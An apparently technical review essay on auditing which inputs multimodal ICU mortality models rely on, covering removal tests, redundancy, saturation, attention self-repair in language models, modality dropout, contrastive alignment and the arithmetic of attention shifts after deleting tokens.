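In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) removed modalities both by retraining and by masking them in a finished model. They also checked what the model learned from whether a test was present, which few studies do.

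The study tested whether radiology reports and ECGs improve predictions of death in hospital within 30 days of admission to intensive care. It used the first intensive care stay of 65,366 adults in MIMIC-IV and only information available in the first six hours. The test set had 9,806 patients, of whom 1,042 died within the 30 days.

The structured record supplied 1,587 features: age, sex and summaries of vital signs, laboratory results and other charted measurements. The ECG input's 110 columns held machine measurements and the 100 most common printed statements, such as "sinus rhythm", but not the raw tracing. Radiology reports were available for only 19.6% of stays. The study excluded all discharge summaries, including the few dated within the first six hours, because staff had filed 98.6% of these early summaries after the window closed. Mortality among patients with early-dated summaries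 was 34.85%, against 12.02% overall, so including them would have leaked information about the outcome.

The study trained five versions of the model, each with five random seeds, and averaged the predictions across seeds. It reported both AUROC and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on how well a model identifies the patients who die.

| Inputs | AUROC | AUPRC | Difference in AUPRC from structured record alone (95% interval) |
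|---|---|---|---|
| Structured record | 0.8969 | 0.5809 | |
| With ECG | 0.8964 | 0.5778 | −0.0032 (−0.0081 to 0.0018) |
| With radiology reports | 0.8971 | 0.5813 | +0.0004 (−0.0036 to 0.0044) |
| With both | 0.8969 | 0.5794 | −0.0015 (−0.0062 to 0.0035) |
| With both, some hidden at random in training | 0.8972 | 0.5778 | −0.0031 (−0.0083 to 0.0022) |

Neither ECGs nor reports produced a reliable gain. Most patients had neither in the window, which could have diluted a real benefit, so the authors repeated each comparison among only the patients who had that input. The result was the same, although the intervals were wider. For the 2,130 patients with an ECG, the difference in AUPRC was −0.0005, with an interval from −0.0179 to 0.0161, so a modest benefit in this group is still possible.

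Radiology reports seemed to help predict death within 48 hours, with a gain of 0.0088, but the gain disappeared when the models were retrained without patients who had died in the first six hours. Nursing and physician notes from an older database, MIMIC-III, also produced no reliable improvement, though that test could exclude only larger effects.

Masking the ECG, the reports or both in the finished three-modality model left its AUROC between 0.8964 and 0.8969. Retraining and masking gave the same result for the group as a whole. Individual predictions could still have changed, because AUROC measures only how they are ranked.

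In the same study, the choice of when to stop training changed AUROC by about 0.001, more than the largest difference between any two versions. Someone who trained each version only once could easily mistake chance variation for the effect of a modality.

The coding of the ECG statements was another complication. The authors entered a zero for any statement the machine did not print, and zeros for every statement if the patient had no ECG. A 1 in any column therefore meant that a clinician had ordered the test, while a row of zeros suggested that nobody had. The model also received separate indicators of whether an ECG and a radiology report were available.

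SHAP estimates how much each input moves a prediction. In a SHAP ranking of all 1,827 inputs, the indicator for whether an ECG was available came 16th and the one for whether a report was available came 18th. The highest-ranked input from the ECG's content, "sinus rhythm", came only 106th, and the ECG's heart rate came 597th. But among patients who had an ECG, "sinus rhythm" rose to 13th.

Ranking columns individually understates the importance of an input spread over many columns. Together, the ECG columns had an importance of 0.0102, about three times the 0.0035 of their indicator. For radiology reports, the contents totalled 0.0020 and the indicator had 0.0034, so the existence of a report seems to have influenced the model more than what the radiologist wrote. The ECG comparison is less certain because the ECG's contents and indicator change together, and SHAP cannot fully separate them.

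The structured record contained similar signals. A linear model that used only the number of times staff had recorded each measurement, and none of the values, reached an AUROC of 0.7900, compared with 0.7310 for SOFA, a standard severity score based on 24 hours of data. Deleting laboratory results would therefore also delete evidence of how closely staff were watching the patient.

In eICU, only 18.4% of the model's structured features could be reconstructed, and the rest had to be filled in. The AUROC was 0.5939 when the rule for filling gaps differed between training and testing, and 0.7268 when the rule was the same. An auditor who removes an input and fills the gap differently than in training could easily mistake the resulting drop in performance for reliance on that input.

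Ismukhamedova and colleagues think redundancy most likely explains the lack of improvement, since the structured record already contains heart rate, rhythm and blood pressure. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Their results show that the model performed about as well without these summaries of the ECG and the reports, though the rankings suggest that it used them a little.

### Measuring the change

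The size of an effect also depends on how the auditor measures it. Suppose the D + L score is a logit, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds of death. The same patient then has these results:

| Replacement for D | Logit | Probability of death | Change in probability | Change in logit | Divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0.982 | | | |
| Mean | 2.0 | 0.881 | −0.101 | −2.0 | 0.073 |
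| Expected value given L | 3.6 | 0.973 | −0.009 | −0.4 | 0.002 |

A **flipped label** is the crudest measure. With a threshold of 0.5, neither replacement changes the prediction from "dies" to "survives", even though one of them halves the logit. A patient whose risk moves from 0.51 to 0.49 does change label, although the risk has barely changed. Flips are useful when crossing the threshold triggers a real decision, but a test that counts only flips will miss a lot of reliance.

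The **change in probability** is easier to relate to care. *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment* (2026) reports it for each modality left out of a model whose average prediction was 0.4041. The change was 0.1437 for background data and operations, 0.1014 for vital signs, 0.0569 for medical codes and 0.0085 for notes. The small figure for notes may only mean that other inputs cover the same facts. Averaging the absolute changes of individual patients is important because a rise for one patient can otherwise cancel a fall for another.

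The **change in logit** gives more weight to changes near 0 or 1 than the change in probability does. A rise from 0.01 to 0.05 and a rise from 0.48 to 0.52 are both changes of 0.04 in probability, but the first, which makes the risk five times as high, is 1.65 on the logit scale and the second is only 0.16. Logits also reveal changes in predictions so close to 0 or 1 that the probability barely changes. However, they can make a clinically trivial change look large, such as a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000, so it is best to report the changes in both logit and probability.

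A **divergence** compares a model's whole output distribution before and after removing the input. The table uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the old probabilities to the new ones, weighted by the old ones. For a single yes-or-no outcome, it adds little information beyond the two probabilities and does not show whether the risk rose or fell. It is more useful when a model chooses among many possible diagnoses, because the probabilities of the alternatives can change while the top choice stays the same.

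**Modality-importance shares** turn such changes into percentages. Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are You Looking at?*, mask one piece of an input at a time, a method called occlusion. They add up the absolute changes in output for each modality, average them over patients, and divide by the total for all modalities:

mᵢ = dᵢ / (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here dᵢ is the average change from masking modality i, and mᵢ is its share. The result depends partly on the size of the masked pieces. According to the paper, masking single pixels would barely affect the model and so would underestimate an image's contribution.

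In four models trained on the same chest X-rays and written reports, the image's share ranged from 2% to 59%. The share therefore describes a particular model, not how informative X-rays are. A large share also doesn't mean that the modality helped. The model with the 59% image share scored 0.892, while a simple network that used only the reports scored 0.921.

Shares also omit the size of the effect. In the D + L example, D and L each get a 50% share whether the auditor uses the mean or the expected value, but removing either input lowers the score by 2 in one case and by 0.4 in the other. An audit that reports shares should also report the raw changes.

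Shares are more useful for comparing two versions of a model. In *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026) compared versions of models that answer questions about images, charts and documents. They estimated each input's share from how much the model's error grew when they suppressed that input. Training a model to preserve its earlier answers while it learned new tasks reduced the average loss of accuracy from 2.72% to 1.57%. But with this training, accuracy barely fell while the shares changed substantially in 66.3% of comparisons, against 14.4% with ordinary training. The models were not clinical, but the same comparison would be useful after a hospital updates a prediction model, because the AUROC might stay stable while the model's reliance on its inputs changes.

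## Why a prediction can stay the same when an input is removed

Deleting the diagnoses from the eICU stay left the prediction unchanged, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the model was depending on other inputs. Other explanations are possible. The model may never have used the diagnoses, or another input may carry the same information. The prediction may have been so close to 0 or 1 that a real change was too small to see, or the comparison may have covered only the predicted label. The diagnoses may have had opposing effects that cancelled out. Training may have made the inputs interchangeable. An auditor can distinguish most of these explanations, but usually not by removing one input for one patient.

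### Unused inputs and redundant inputs

Suppose a model reads two yes-or-no inputs: D is 1 if the patient has a serious diagnosis, and L is 1 if a laboratory result is abnormal. The model computes

logit of death = −2 + 4 × max(D, L)

where max(D, L) is the larger of the two. The model therefore adds 4 if either warning sign is present, and adds nothing more if both are. For a patient with both, the logit is 2 and the risk is 0.88. If an auditor deletes the diagnosis, so that D becomes 0, the maximum is still 1 and the risk is still 0.88. Deleting only the laboratory result also leaves it at 0.88. Deleting both lowers the logit to −2 and the risk to 0.12.

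The two inputs are redundant because they carry the same information about the outcome, and the model needs only one of them. Removing only the diagnosis leaves the prediction unchanged, just as it would if the model ignored the diagnosis. The table compares this either-or model with three others that predict the same risk for this patient from the full record.

| Added to −2 | Full record | Without D | Without L | Without both |
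|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4L (ignores the diagnosis) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 4D (ignores the laboratory result) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2D + 2L | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 4 × max(D, L) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

An auditor who deletes only the diagnosis cannot distinguish the first model from the last. Deleting only the laboratory result separates them.

Patients whose inputs conflict also help distinguish the two models. For a patient with the diagnosis but a normal laboratory result, the model that ignores diagnoses predicts 0.12, while the either-or model predicts 0.88 and falls to 0.12 when the auditor deletes the diagnosis. The either-or model's prediction can therefore stay the same without the diagnosis for one patient and depend on it completely for another, which a test on a single stay cannot reveal.

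Both explanations are plausible for the eICU case. When Wang and colleagues prepared the data for their encoders, they dropped every diagnosis, treatment and drug that appeared in fewer than 5% of stays. If this patient's main problem was uncommon, the diagnosis embeddings may have contained little useful information. The diagnoses could just as easily have been redundant, because treatments often indicate what a patient has. For example, a record that lists antibiotics and drugs to raise blood pressure suggests septic shock even if nobody entered the diagnosis. The model also had the acute physiology scores, which measure how sick the patient was, from minute zero.

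### The firing-squad problem

Redundancy is an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the reasoning behind removal tests to David Hume, who in 1748 described a cause as something without which the effect would never have existed. In 1973 David Lewis defined this more exactly, saying that an event E depends on C if E would happen with C but not without it. By that standard, the 0.88 prediction in the either-or model depends on neither the diagnosis nor the laboratory result, even though removing both would lower it to 0.12.

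The computer scientist Judea Pearl used the common example of a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would be fatal. If either soldier had not fired, the other's shot would still have killed the prisoner, so each soldier seems innocent. Their responsibility becomes clear only when we ask what would have happened if neither had fired.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), the term in standard usage refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. Mueller argues that intervening on one part of a neural network at a time will systematically miss such causes. Lewis accepted that counterfactual dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Some later theories allow other factors to be held at different values when testing whether something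 is a cause. If L is fixed at 0, deleting D lowers the risk from 0.88 to 0.12, so the diagnosis counts as a cause under these theories.

In a variant of the story, the second soldier waits and fires only if the first does not. The first soldier fires and kills the prisoner. The second contributes nothing, but would have killed the prisoner if the first had not fired. This is called preemption, and it also occurs in the earlier example of a program that reads a blood test only when the problem list is empty.

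The either-or formula is consistent with both explanations. One programmer could implement it by always reading both inputs, and another by reading L only when D is 0. The two programs would give the same prediction for every possible patient, so deleting or changing inputs could not tell them apart. To find out whether the laboratory result contributed to the original prediction, an auditor has to examine the computation as well as its output.

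### Predictions close to 0 or 1

The conversion from logit to probability is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends, an effect called saturation. A one-unit fall in the logit moves a risk of 0.50 to 0.27 but a risk of 0.993 only to 0.982, although the model has lost the same amount of evidence in both cases. The second change would be almost invisible on a trajectory plotted from 0 to 1. Saturation also affects low risks, which matters because most intensive care patients survive. A one-unit rise in the logit moves a risk of 0.007 only to 0.018.

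A predicted label can stay the same through even larger changes in the logit. For example, a risk of 0.993 stays above a threshold of 0.5 until the logit has fallen by about five units. Wang and colleagues describe the eICU trajectory as unaltered, but their caption gives no probabilities or logits, so saturation could explain the result.

Comparing logits does not reveal saturation inside the model, however. Suppose the formula is −2 + 4 × min(1, D + L), which adds the two signs but caps the total at 1. For yes-or-no inputs, this model gives the same results as the either-or model. The two models differ when the evidence is weaker. If D and L can take values between 0 and 1 and both are 0.5, the capped model predicts 0.88 with the diagnosis and 0.50 without it. The either-or model predicts 0.50 in both cases. An auditor who suspects a cap should therefore repeat the removal on patients with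 milder abnormalities.

### Effects that cancel

An input can affect a prediction in two opposite ways. In the hypothetical ECG example, the test's existence raised the estimated risk while its normal result lowered it. A single diagnosis can also have opposite effects. When a patient has diabetic ketoacidosis, a model might add 1 to the logit because the condition is an emergency and subtract 1 because it is a treatable cause of the patient's acidic blood. Deleting the diagnosis would then leave the prediction unchanged.

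Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. So A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. Similarly, deleting the diagnoses from a clinical model's input can change an internal quantity that influences the prediction, yet leave the prediction the same.

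If the two effects are unrelated, they will rarely cancel exactly in many patients, so the average absolute change in the prediction across a few hundred hospital stays would reveal them. Cancellation is harder to detect when one part of the network systematically counteracts another, as parts of language models do.

### Attention self-repair

Redundancy can also arise within the attention step. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls one form "attention self-repair". If two tokens have large attention weights and similar value vectors, suppressing one moves its weight to the other, and the output barely changes.

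One example has three tokens with attention weights [0.5, 0.5, 0] and values [1, 1, 0]. The output is the weighted sum of the values, which is 1. Suppressing a token means making its attention score so low that softmax gives it no weight.

| Suppressed | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | [0.5, 0.5, 0] | 1 |
| First token | [0, 1, 0] | 1 |
| Second token | [1, 0, 0] | 1 |
| First and second tokens | [0, 0, 1] | 0 |

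This is the either-or model again, now produced by softmax. Edin and colleagues also show that it misleads methods based on gradients, which estimate importance from the effect of a very small change. Let a_j be the attention score of token j and s_j its weight, and let g_j be the rate at which the output z changes with s_j. Raising a score raises its own weight at the rate s_j(1 − s_j) and lowers every other weight s_k at the rate s_j s_k. The total effect of the score on the output is therefore

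∂z/∂a_j = g_j s_j(1 − s_j) − Σ_{k≠j} g_k s_j s_k

The weights sum to one, so 1 − s_j is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting that sum gives

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_{k≠j} s_k(g_j − g_k)

The formula uses g only through differences between tokens. In the example, g is simply the value, so for the first token the formula gives 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. This token has half of the attention and supplies half of the output, but its score has a gradient of zero. If the second token's value were 0 instead of 1, the gradient would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

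In practice, weights are never exactly zero and values are rarely identical, so the gradient usually becomes small but not zero. With weights of [0.49, 0.49, 0.02] and the original values, the gradient is 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098.

To see how often this happens, Edin and colleagues studied language models on question answering, fact checking and sentiment classification, among other tasks. Among the 1% of attention weights that mattered most, they looked for cases where at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal effects on the output. They found self-repair in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, suppressing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each alone. But each case concerns only one of the many attention operations a model performs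 on an input, so the counts do not show how often self-repair keeps the final prediction unchanged.

Attention self-repair could produce much of what Wang and colleagues saw. If the diagnosis tokens and the second laboratory token had similar value vectors, deleting the diagnoses would shift attention weight to the laboratory token and leave the prediction unchanged. Self-repair alone would not explain why attention to demographics fell, because softmax raises all the remaining weights if nothing else changes. If self-repair did occur, the laboratory token may already have contributed to the original prediction, as the second token does in the example.

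### Compensation between components

Similar effects occur between different layers of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They first measured how much each layer's output directly raised the logit of the model's preferred next word. Then they replaced one attention layer's output with its output from a different prompt, ran the rest of the model and measured every layer again.

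The logit fell by much less than the replaced layer's direct contribution because the later layers changed their own contributions in response. In one case, after the researchers replaced attention layer 18, the direct contribution of layer 20 rose substantially. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred word, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

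An earlier group had suggested that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without any form of dropout. They also asked whether the responsible component is the one that had the effect in the intact network or the ones that compensate for its removal, a question that applies directly to audits.

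In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) examined individual attention heads in several families of models, using general text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the expected drop in a logit when a head is removed, minus the actual drop. For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely from one word to the next. Sometimes the later layers overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

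One of the two mechanisms Rushing and Nanda found is layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal vector by its overall size. Removing a component usually makes the vector smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. This made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, although they treat the figure as a rough guide. The amplification also depends on how the component is removed. For one head, replacing its output with zeros triggered amplification on every word they examined, while replacing it with outputs from other text did so on about 91% of words.

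The other mechanism, called anti-erasure, is a form of cancellation. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1. The smaller drop looks like compensation, but no other component has replaced the early one.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and warned that some of it may be a side effect of putting the model into a state that did not occur in training. They also discussed a more speculative account, in which each layer refines a running estimate. On this account, a later head may perform a task that an earlier head left undone.

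### Whether the dependence existed before the removal

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, looked for backups in GPT-2's handling of sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three main attention heads that copy the right name and eight backups. In the intact model, the right name's logit is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing the three main heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Removing them together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

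Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model cannot always distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method therefore measures each candidate's effect with the main heads in place and again with them removed, then ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. It reached an AUROC of 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score was only about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

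This makes it natural to think of a backup as a part that switches on after a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent switch is usually a steady opposition that was already present. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of just deleting that signal, they varied its strength, which they call the dose λ. A dose of 1 is the intact model, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the right answer at each dose. The contributions approximately followed a straight line:

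E(λ) = own + γλ

Here γ is the unit's response to the main signal, and "own" is the contribution that does not depend on that signal. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these 68, so those units contributed more as the main signal weakened. They call these 52 units counterweights. The counterweight they feature from the Mistral model contributed 1.5 against the right answer in the intact model, and 3.2 in favor of it after they reversed the main signal strongly enough.

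A unit that switched on at a threshold would give a flat line followed by a jump. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at the half doses, where the typical prediction error was 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

The two papers are fairly easy to reconcile, because a unit can look dormant in the intact model while following the same rule throughout. A unit with an own contribution of 1 and a slope of −1 contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 after the main signal is removed. The either-or model behaves the same way. For a patient with L = 1, the laboratory result contributes 4 × (1 − D) to the logit, which is 0 when the diagnosis is fully present (D = 1), 2 when D is 0.5 and 4 when D is 0. Deleting the diagnosis changes the value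 of D but leaves this formula the same.

In the eICU case, Wang and colleagues call the reliance on the laboratory token "new" but also interpret it as a hidden dependency. The model's weights did not change between the two runs, so it could already predict from the laboratory result before the diagnoses were deleted. But that result may have supported the original prediction, had no effect on it or pushed against it. A dependence that appears after the deletion is evidence of how the model behaves without diagnoses. It is evidence of hidden reliance in the original prediction only if the auditor also tests the laboratory result with the diagnoses still in place.

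These studies of compensation used language models on text, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to clinical records. Wang and colleagues started from similar models but fine-tuned them on patient events. The interventions also differ. Removing one attention head leaves the original sentence intact, so other heads can still extract the same information from it. Deleting every diagnosis token removes the diagnoses from the record, so the network can recover that information only from other inputs. Compensation after such a deletion therefore requires some redundancy in the data as well as in the network.

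### Modality dropout

Some developers train models to work without any one modality, usually through modality dropout, which hides whole modalities at random during training. Caruso, Guarrasi and Soda (2026), in *Resilient Vision-Tabular Multimodal Learning under Modality Missingness*, used it to train a model that detects 14 kinds of finding from chest X-rays and clinical data. Each time a patient with both modalities came up in training, the procedure had a 30% chance of hiding one of them. It never hid a patient's only modality. Wang and colleagues used a rate of 20% when they fine-tuned their decoders.

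The four made-up models show why this favours redundancy. If D and L always agree in the training data, the four formulas make identical predictions on complete records, so training does not favour any of them. Hiding one input at random makes their predictions differ. For a patient with both signs, the model that ignores the diagnosis gives a risk of 0.12 when the laboratory result is hidden, and the model that adds 2 for each sign gives 0.50 when either is hidden. Only the either-or model still gives 0.88 whichever input is hidden, so training moves a sufficiently flexible network towards it.

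Real inputs overlap only partly, and a good model should be less certain when one is missing. Modality dropout therefore makes a model less sensitive to the removal of an input, but does not necessarily keep its prediction from changing. The non-contrastive model that Wang and colleagues tested was also trained with modality dropout, and it still changed its prediction in both MIMIC-IV stays.

Caruso and colleagues want this redundancy. They write that dropout keeps the model from relying too much on one dominant modality and encourages "redundancy across sources", although they also say it encourages representations that are "non-redundant". They tested the model on 62,071 pairs of X-rays and clinical records, hiding one modality for up to 75% of the training patients or up to 100% of the test patients. Their model performed best throughout and lost accuracy more gradually than the alternatives,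 which would make it useful to a hospital. With a version of the common practice of filling gaps with zeros, accuracy collapsed when clinical data became scarce in training. However, the model also masks missing inputs in its attention layers, and the comparisons do not isolate the effect of dropout.

### Masked Global Alignment

Contrastive pre-training goes further by trying to make the embeddings themselves similar. Wang and colleagues call their version Masked Global Alignment. For each batch of patients, it works as follows:

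1. Encode each available modality as a list of numbers, and use the learned "missing" vector for any that are absent or hidden.
2. Rescale every vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
3. Choose one available modality as the anchor. Average the patient's other available modalities and rescale the result to length 1. This is the patient's "complementary centroid".
4. Compare the anchor with its own patient's centroid and with the centroids of the other patients in the batch.
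5. Adjust the encoders so that the anchor moves closer to its own centroid and further from the others.

The centroid leaves out the anchor because otherwise the encoders could improve their score by matching a modality with itself. The loss for one anchor is

loss = −log [ exp(z·c / τ) / (exp(z·c / τ) + Σ exp(z·v / τ)) ]

where z is the anchor, c is its own patient's centroid, each v is another patient's centroid, and τ is a learned constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

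For example, suppose τ is 0.5 and the anchor has a dot product of 0.8 with its own centroid and 0.2 and 0.1 with those of two other patients. Dividing each dot product by τ and exponentiating gives 4.95, 1.49 and 1.22. The patient's own centroid accounts for 0.65 of the total, and the loss is 0.44. If the anchor matched all three centroids equally well, that share would be one third and the loss would be 1.10.

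A patient needs at least two modalities to provide an anchor and a centroid. A patient with only one can still appear among the "other patients", represented by that single embedding. In MIMIC-IV, therefore, only about one stay in seven could be used to train the encoders to match embeddings from the same patient.

Wang and colleagues checked the result with a retrieval test. They used a patient's embedding from one modality to search for the same patient's embedding from another.

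| Database | Right patient ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | Ranked first by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 5.18% | 5.69% | 8.41% | 0.14% |
| eICU | 1.80% | 1.92% | 3.02% | 0.003% |

The first-place rates are 37 times better than chance in MIMIC-IV and 600 times better in eICU, so the encoders clearly learned something about which embeddings belong together. But the search put the wrong patient first about 95% of the time in MIMIC-IV and 98% in eICU. The lower first-place rate in eICU does not mean that its alignment was worse, because the search had more candidates there. Judging by the chance rates, it had tens of thousands in eICU and only about 700 in MIMIC-IV.

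They also report a silhouette score of 0.009, which measures how far the embeddings separate into groups by modality. A score near zero means that the modalities overlap. They interpret this as successful integration in the main text, but a caption in the appendix describes lower scores as a sign of disruption. Overlap alone is weak evidence of integration, because a diagnosis embedding could lie among the laboratory embeddings and still be far from the same patient's laboratory embedding.

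The alignment is therefore partial, at least for identifying patients. Two embeddings could still be interchangeable for a prediction if they agreed only on how sick the patient was, and the retrieval test does not measure that agreement.

### Robust models and less sensitive tests

There is a good case for this kind of training because records have gaps, and a model that fails whenever a feed is late is dangerous. It is an advantage if a prediction holds up when a modality is missing, and removing the modality is the right way to test for that. Alignment did not improve predictions everywhere, and the eICU scores were slightly lower. One possible reason is that the contrastive objective rewards information that modalities share and does nothing to preserve what only one of them contains.

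The same alignment training, however, weakens the test for an auditor who wants to know what the intact model uses. If alignment were perfect, all of a patient's embeddings would be identical. Their value vectors in the first attention layer would be identical too, and any weighted average of them would be the same vector. Apart from the effect of the prediction markers, an auditor could delete any one modality without changing that layer's output. Each modality would therefore appear unimportant, even though the model was using all of them.

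The danger is greatest when the model should not use one of the inputs. Suppose D in the either-or model stands for a type of insurance instead of a diagnosis. Removing the insurance input doesn't change the prediction for any patient with abnormal laboratory results, so an auditor who tests only those patients will report that the model does not rely on it. But for a patient with normal results, having that type of insurance raises the predicted risk from 0.12 to 0.88.

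The contrastive model's predictions and attention stayed the same in all three of Wang and colleagues' deletions. It is fair to conclude that the model was robust to missing data for those three stays. Wang and colleagues also interpret the result as a sign of sounder reasoning, but a model that had learned to treat its inputs as interchangeable would behave the same way, whether or not those inputs were good reasons for the prediction.

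## What a shift in attention does and does not show

After Wang and colleagues deleted the diagnoses from the eICU stay, the non-contrastive model gave more attention weight to a laboratory token, which they interpreted as a new reliance. Some increase was to be expected anyway, because attention weights sum to one and the weight on the diagnoses had to go to the remaining tokens.

### The arithmetic of deletion

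Deleting a token with weight r removes a fraction r of the total by which softmax divides. If the other scores stay the same, every surviving weight therefore grows by the same factor:

new weight = old weight / (1 − r)

Suppose a prediction marker gives 0.30 of its weight to demographics, 0.40 to a diagnosis, and 0.10 and 0.20 to two laboratory results. Deleting the diagnosis multiplies the other weights by 1/0.6, or 1.67. The table compares these default weights with made-up weights that an auditor might observe.

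| Token | Before | Default after deletion | Observed after deletion | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.40 | | | |
| First laboratory result | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Second laboratory result | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.60 | +0.27 |

Removing the diagnosis automatically raises the attention on the second laboratory result from 0.20 to 0.33, even though the model matches that result to the marker exactly as before. A heat map would show a brighter band over that token, but the change would reflect only the missing diagnosis.

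Unlike a rise, a fall in a surviving token's weight shows that the scores changed. If the scores stay the same, each surviving weight is multiplied by 1/(1 − r), which is never less than one. In the eICU case the demographics token lost weight, so the scores changed. Wang and colleagues mention this fall after the rise on the laboratory token, as "a lesser dependence on demographic information", but the fall is better evidence of a change inside the model.

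The quantity to report is therefore the excess attention shift, which is the observed weight minus the default:

excess = observed weight − old weight / (1 − r)

In the made-up case, the weight on the second laboratory result rose by 0.40, with 0.13 from the arithmetic and 0.27 in excess of that. The weight on demographics fell by only 0.05, but ended 0.25 below its default. The excesses always sum to zero because the actual and default weights each sum to one. Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, so a rise in one token's score and a fall in another's can be the same change. Here the score of the second laboratory result rose by about 1.3 relative to that of demographics, but we can't tell from the weights which of the two scores changed.

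In the time-series case, attention may have shifted without any change in the scores. If the hourly measurements held 0.90 of the weight, deleting them would multiply every other weight by ten. A demographics token with a weight of 0.06 would rise to 0.60, going from barely visible in the first heat map to dominant in the second. Checking whether this happened would require the actual weights.

### Computing the default correctly

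The default has to be calculated separately for each head. Suppose one head gives 0.8 of its weight to the diagnosis and 0.2 to a laboratory result, while a second gives all of its weight to demographics. The average weights are 0.4 for the diagnosis, 0.1 for the laboratory result and 0.5 for demographics. When the diagnosis is removed, the first head gives all of its weight to the laboratory result and the second does not change, so the laboratory result's average rises from 0.1 to 0.5 even though no score has changed. Someone who applied the formula to the averages would expect only 0.17 and would wrongly report a large excess.

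The default also differs between prediction markers. In a causal model, tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so markers before the first diagnosis should have exactly the same weights in both runs. Comparing those weights is a useful check that the deletion worked as intended. For later markers, r is the combined weight of all the deleted tokens, including any prediction markers removed with them.

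Even then, the default is exact only in the first layer, and only if position doesn't matter. The decoders that Wang and colleagues used include the distance between two tokens in the attention score, so removing the events between them can by itself change the score. The bigger problem is in deeper layers, where the queries and keys are computed from token representations that already contain information from the diagnoses. Removing the diagnoses changes those representations, so an excess in the final layer of a 32-layer model is the combined result of changes in all the layers before it.

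An auditor can separate the two effects by blocking attention to the diagnoses in the final layer only. The earlier layers still run as usual, so the scores stay the same and the weights follow the formula exactly. Any further shift after a full deletion comes from the earlier layers. The auditor could also delete other events that held a similar share of the weight. If any deletion of that size produces a further shift, the auditor can learn little about diagnoses from it.

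### What the heat map leaves out

Even if the auditor has done all this and found a real excess, the heat map shows only attention weights from one layer, averaged over heads.

Attention weights leave out the value vectors, so a token can have a large weight and contribute little. In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) worked with models that answer questions about images. They wanted to discard most of the image tokens without losing accuracy, and compared ways of choosing which to keep. Keeping the ten tokens that received the most attention from the last word of the question scored 25.4 on the MM-Vet benchmark. Choosing tokens by how much the attention output changed without them, which takes the value vectors into account, scored 31.9. The gain on three other benchmarks was one point or less.

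The same study gives stronger evidence against using attention from the final layer. The researchers masked the 10% of image tokens with the most attention at different depths of LLaVA-v1.5, a seven-billion-parameter model. In the first two layers, this did not affect accuracy on GQA, a test of visual reasoning. In layers 9 to 15, it lowered accuracy from 61.95 to 54.09, while masking the 10% with the least attention made almost no difference. Discarding every image token from layer 26 onwards still gave an accuracy of 61.91, because the model had already transferred the relevant information from the image tokens to the text tokens.

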